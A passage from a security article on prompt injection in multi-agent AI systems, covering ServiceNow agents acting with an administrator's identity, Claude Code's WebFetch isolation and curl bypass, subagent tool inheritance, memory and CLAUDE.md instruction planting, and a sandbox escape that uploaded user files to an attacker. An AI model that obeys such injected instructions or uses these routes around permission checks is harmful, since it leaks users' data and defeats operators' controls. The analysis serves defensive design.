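The access rules did not help, because they applied to the administrator. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* explains that an agent runs by default with the identity of whoever invoked it. An access list determines who may invoke an agent, but not what the agent may do afterwards. When one agent calls another, the software checks the second agent's access list against the identity the first was running under. With default settings, every step therefore used the administrator's identity, even though the request came from someone without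 access to the ticket. The OMNI-LEAK attack exploited the same weakness.

ServiceNow also offers role masking, which limits the roles an agent can use when it runs as its user. This could stop an agent from handing out administrator rights. It would be less useful against the copying attack, because the record agent needs access to tickets for its normal work.

### How far an injection can reach

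When agents can enlist each other, one agent's tool list understates what an injection might achieve. If *T(b)* is again the set of tools registered to agent *b*, an injection that takes over agent *a* can at most use

*E(a)* = the union of *T(b)* over *a* itself and every agent *b* that *a* can reach, directly or through others

It can use all of *E(a)* only if the other agents comply. ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents reference* gives a default limit of 20 tools per agent, so a team of ten agents could expose up to 200 tools to one ticket. Publishing an eleventh agent to the same assistant would enlarge *E(a)* for the other ten, even if nobody edited their tool lists.

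AppOmni recommends splitting agents into teams that each contain only what one task needs. This makes *E(a)* smaller, and the software can enforce the split whatever the models write. The split works less well if one agent already combines reading and acting. For example, ServiceNow's *Building AI Agents Guide* recommends a single agent for looking up and updating an incident because both actions use the same table. Like MultiAgentDojo, this approach divides tools by subject rather than by trust.

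ServiceNow's stock agents vary widely in what their tools allow. According to ServiceNow, one extracts details from emails and can also send email, so it resembles the undivided assistant that Cheng and Tsao started from. Another retrieves background information about an incident, and ServiceNow describes it as strictly read-only. That agent would suit the role of reading agent, but only on a team where it couldn't call on an agent that can write.

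Costello's second recommendation is to require approval for tools that change records or send email. He found that the attacks succeeded only when tools ran without approval. ServiceNow's *Add tools and information to an AI agent* says that an administrator can choose this "supervised" mode when creating a tool. One system property overrides supervised mode and lets a whole workflow run by itself, but it is off by default. According to ServiceNow's August 2026 description, the record agent also shows the user a record and waits for approval before changing anything. A user who had asked only for a category would have a fair chance of noticing a request to copy a different ticket.

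ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended, and it updated its documentation. He agreed that this was not a bug in the AI, calling it "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". He does not mention any change to the defaults.

AppOmni gives no success rate, and it sells AgentGuard, which it announced that same month as protection against such attacks. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products hosted at MIT, lists the work as risk research, not an incident. The demonstration is therefore good evidence that the route existed, but it does not show how often attackers have used it.

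### Claude Code: a separate context for web pages

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, partly separates reading from acting. When the main agent opens a web page with the WebFetch tool, it supplies an address and a question. For most fetches, according to Anthropic's documentation, a separate model call reads the page and answers the question, and the main agent receives only the answer. Anthropic calls the method "lossy by design", because the main agent may never receive information it didn't ask for.

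Anthropic lists the separate context among Claude Code's safeguards and says its purpose is "to avoid injecting potentially malicious prompts". It also cautions that "no system is completely immune to all attacks".

That caution fits the design. The main agent doesn't see the page's original wording, which removes the easiest route for an injection. But Anthropic doesn't describe a fixed format for the answer, so the main agent is exposed in the same way as in Cheng and Tsao's free-text configuration. Anthropic doesn't give an attack success rate for this safeguard alone.

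The main agent can also get the unprocessed page by running `curl`, a command-line program for downloading files. Anthropic suggests this when an answer leaves something out, and WebFetch's error messages include the same suggestion for local servers. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before running `curl`, unless the user has already allowed it. In auto mode, a classifier makes most of these decisions, so access to the raw page may depend on another model. To maintain the separation, a company has to block `curl` and every other command that can download a page.

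WebFetch can also leak private data through the addresses it requests, like the leaky summariser's fetching tool in Dongol's proof. In Manual mode, Claude Code limits this by asking for approval before it visits most new domains. If a page redirects to a different host, WebFetch returns the new address and stops, so the agent has to make a second call, which also goes through the permission rules.

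### What a tool list depends on

A structural guarantee needs software outside the model to enforce the tool list, and the list has to cover every way of performing the forbidden action. Bedrock's rule against revealing tools provided no such guarantee because it was only text in the supervisor's prompt. Claude Code checks each helper agent's calls against the user's rules, but a rule that names one tool can miss another with the same abilities. On Windows, for example, a rule against a command in the Bash shell doesn't apply to PowerShell, another shell. Anthropic therefore turns PowerShell off by default whenever the user denies anything in Bash. A rule against reading a file also blocks edits to it, but only in recent versions of Claude Code.

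Helper agents must not receive tools merely because their parent has them. In Claude Code, a new helper, called a subagent, inherits every tool available to subagents unless its definition restricts them. There are two ways to do so:

| Setting | What the subagent gets | Effect of adding a new tool later |
|---|---|---|
| Neither list | Every tool available to subagents | The subagent gets it too |
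| List of forbidden tools | Everything except those tools | The subagent gets it unless someone extends the list |
| List of permitted tools | Those tools, plus a hand-back tool in some cases | The subagent doesn't get it |

Only the last setting follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. A "forked" subagent also inherits its parent's whole conversation, including any untrusted content, so an acting agent forked from one that has read a malicious file is exposed to that file's contents too.

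Tool lists also omit shared memory, files and settings. If the reading agent can write something that the acting agent later loads, it can bypass any check on the messages between them. ServiceNow's agents by default share a summary of earlier work within a conversation, and they keep "episodic" memories of past interactions for later use. Unit 42 explains that Bedrock's optional memory stores summaries of conversations, typically under a separate identifier for each user. This keeps users' memories separate, but a user's later sessions still draw on the same memory as earlier ones. Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* uses a proof of concept to show how an injection can plant instructions in this memory.

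Agents can also pass instructions to each other through ordinary files. When Claude Code views a file, it may load an instruction file named CLAUDE.md from the same part of the project. A reading agent with permission to write there could leave instructions for an agent with more tools. A developer can prevent this by making those locations read-only for the reading agent or treating everything in them as untrusted.

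Agents must not be able to find or call one another outside the permitted channels. Turning off discovery closes the documented route, but testers also need to look for unintended routes.

An unintended channel can even run through an address that the developer has allowed. Anthropic claims that Claude Code's sandbox, which restricts file and network access, fully isolates "even a successful prompt injection". Its Claude Cowork product, which runs code in a virtual machine with access to a selected folder, also had network restrictions, but an outside party found a way past them (InfoQ, 2026). A malicious file made Claude upload the user's files to an attacker's account through Anthropic's own file service. The network check allowed the upload because Anthropic's domain was on the list of permitted destinations, regardless of the account used. Anthropic has since added a proxy inside the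 virtual machine that accepts only that machine's own session token, so it rejects uploads that use an attacker's credentials even though the domain is still permitted.
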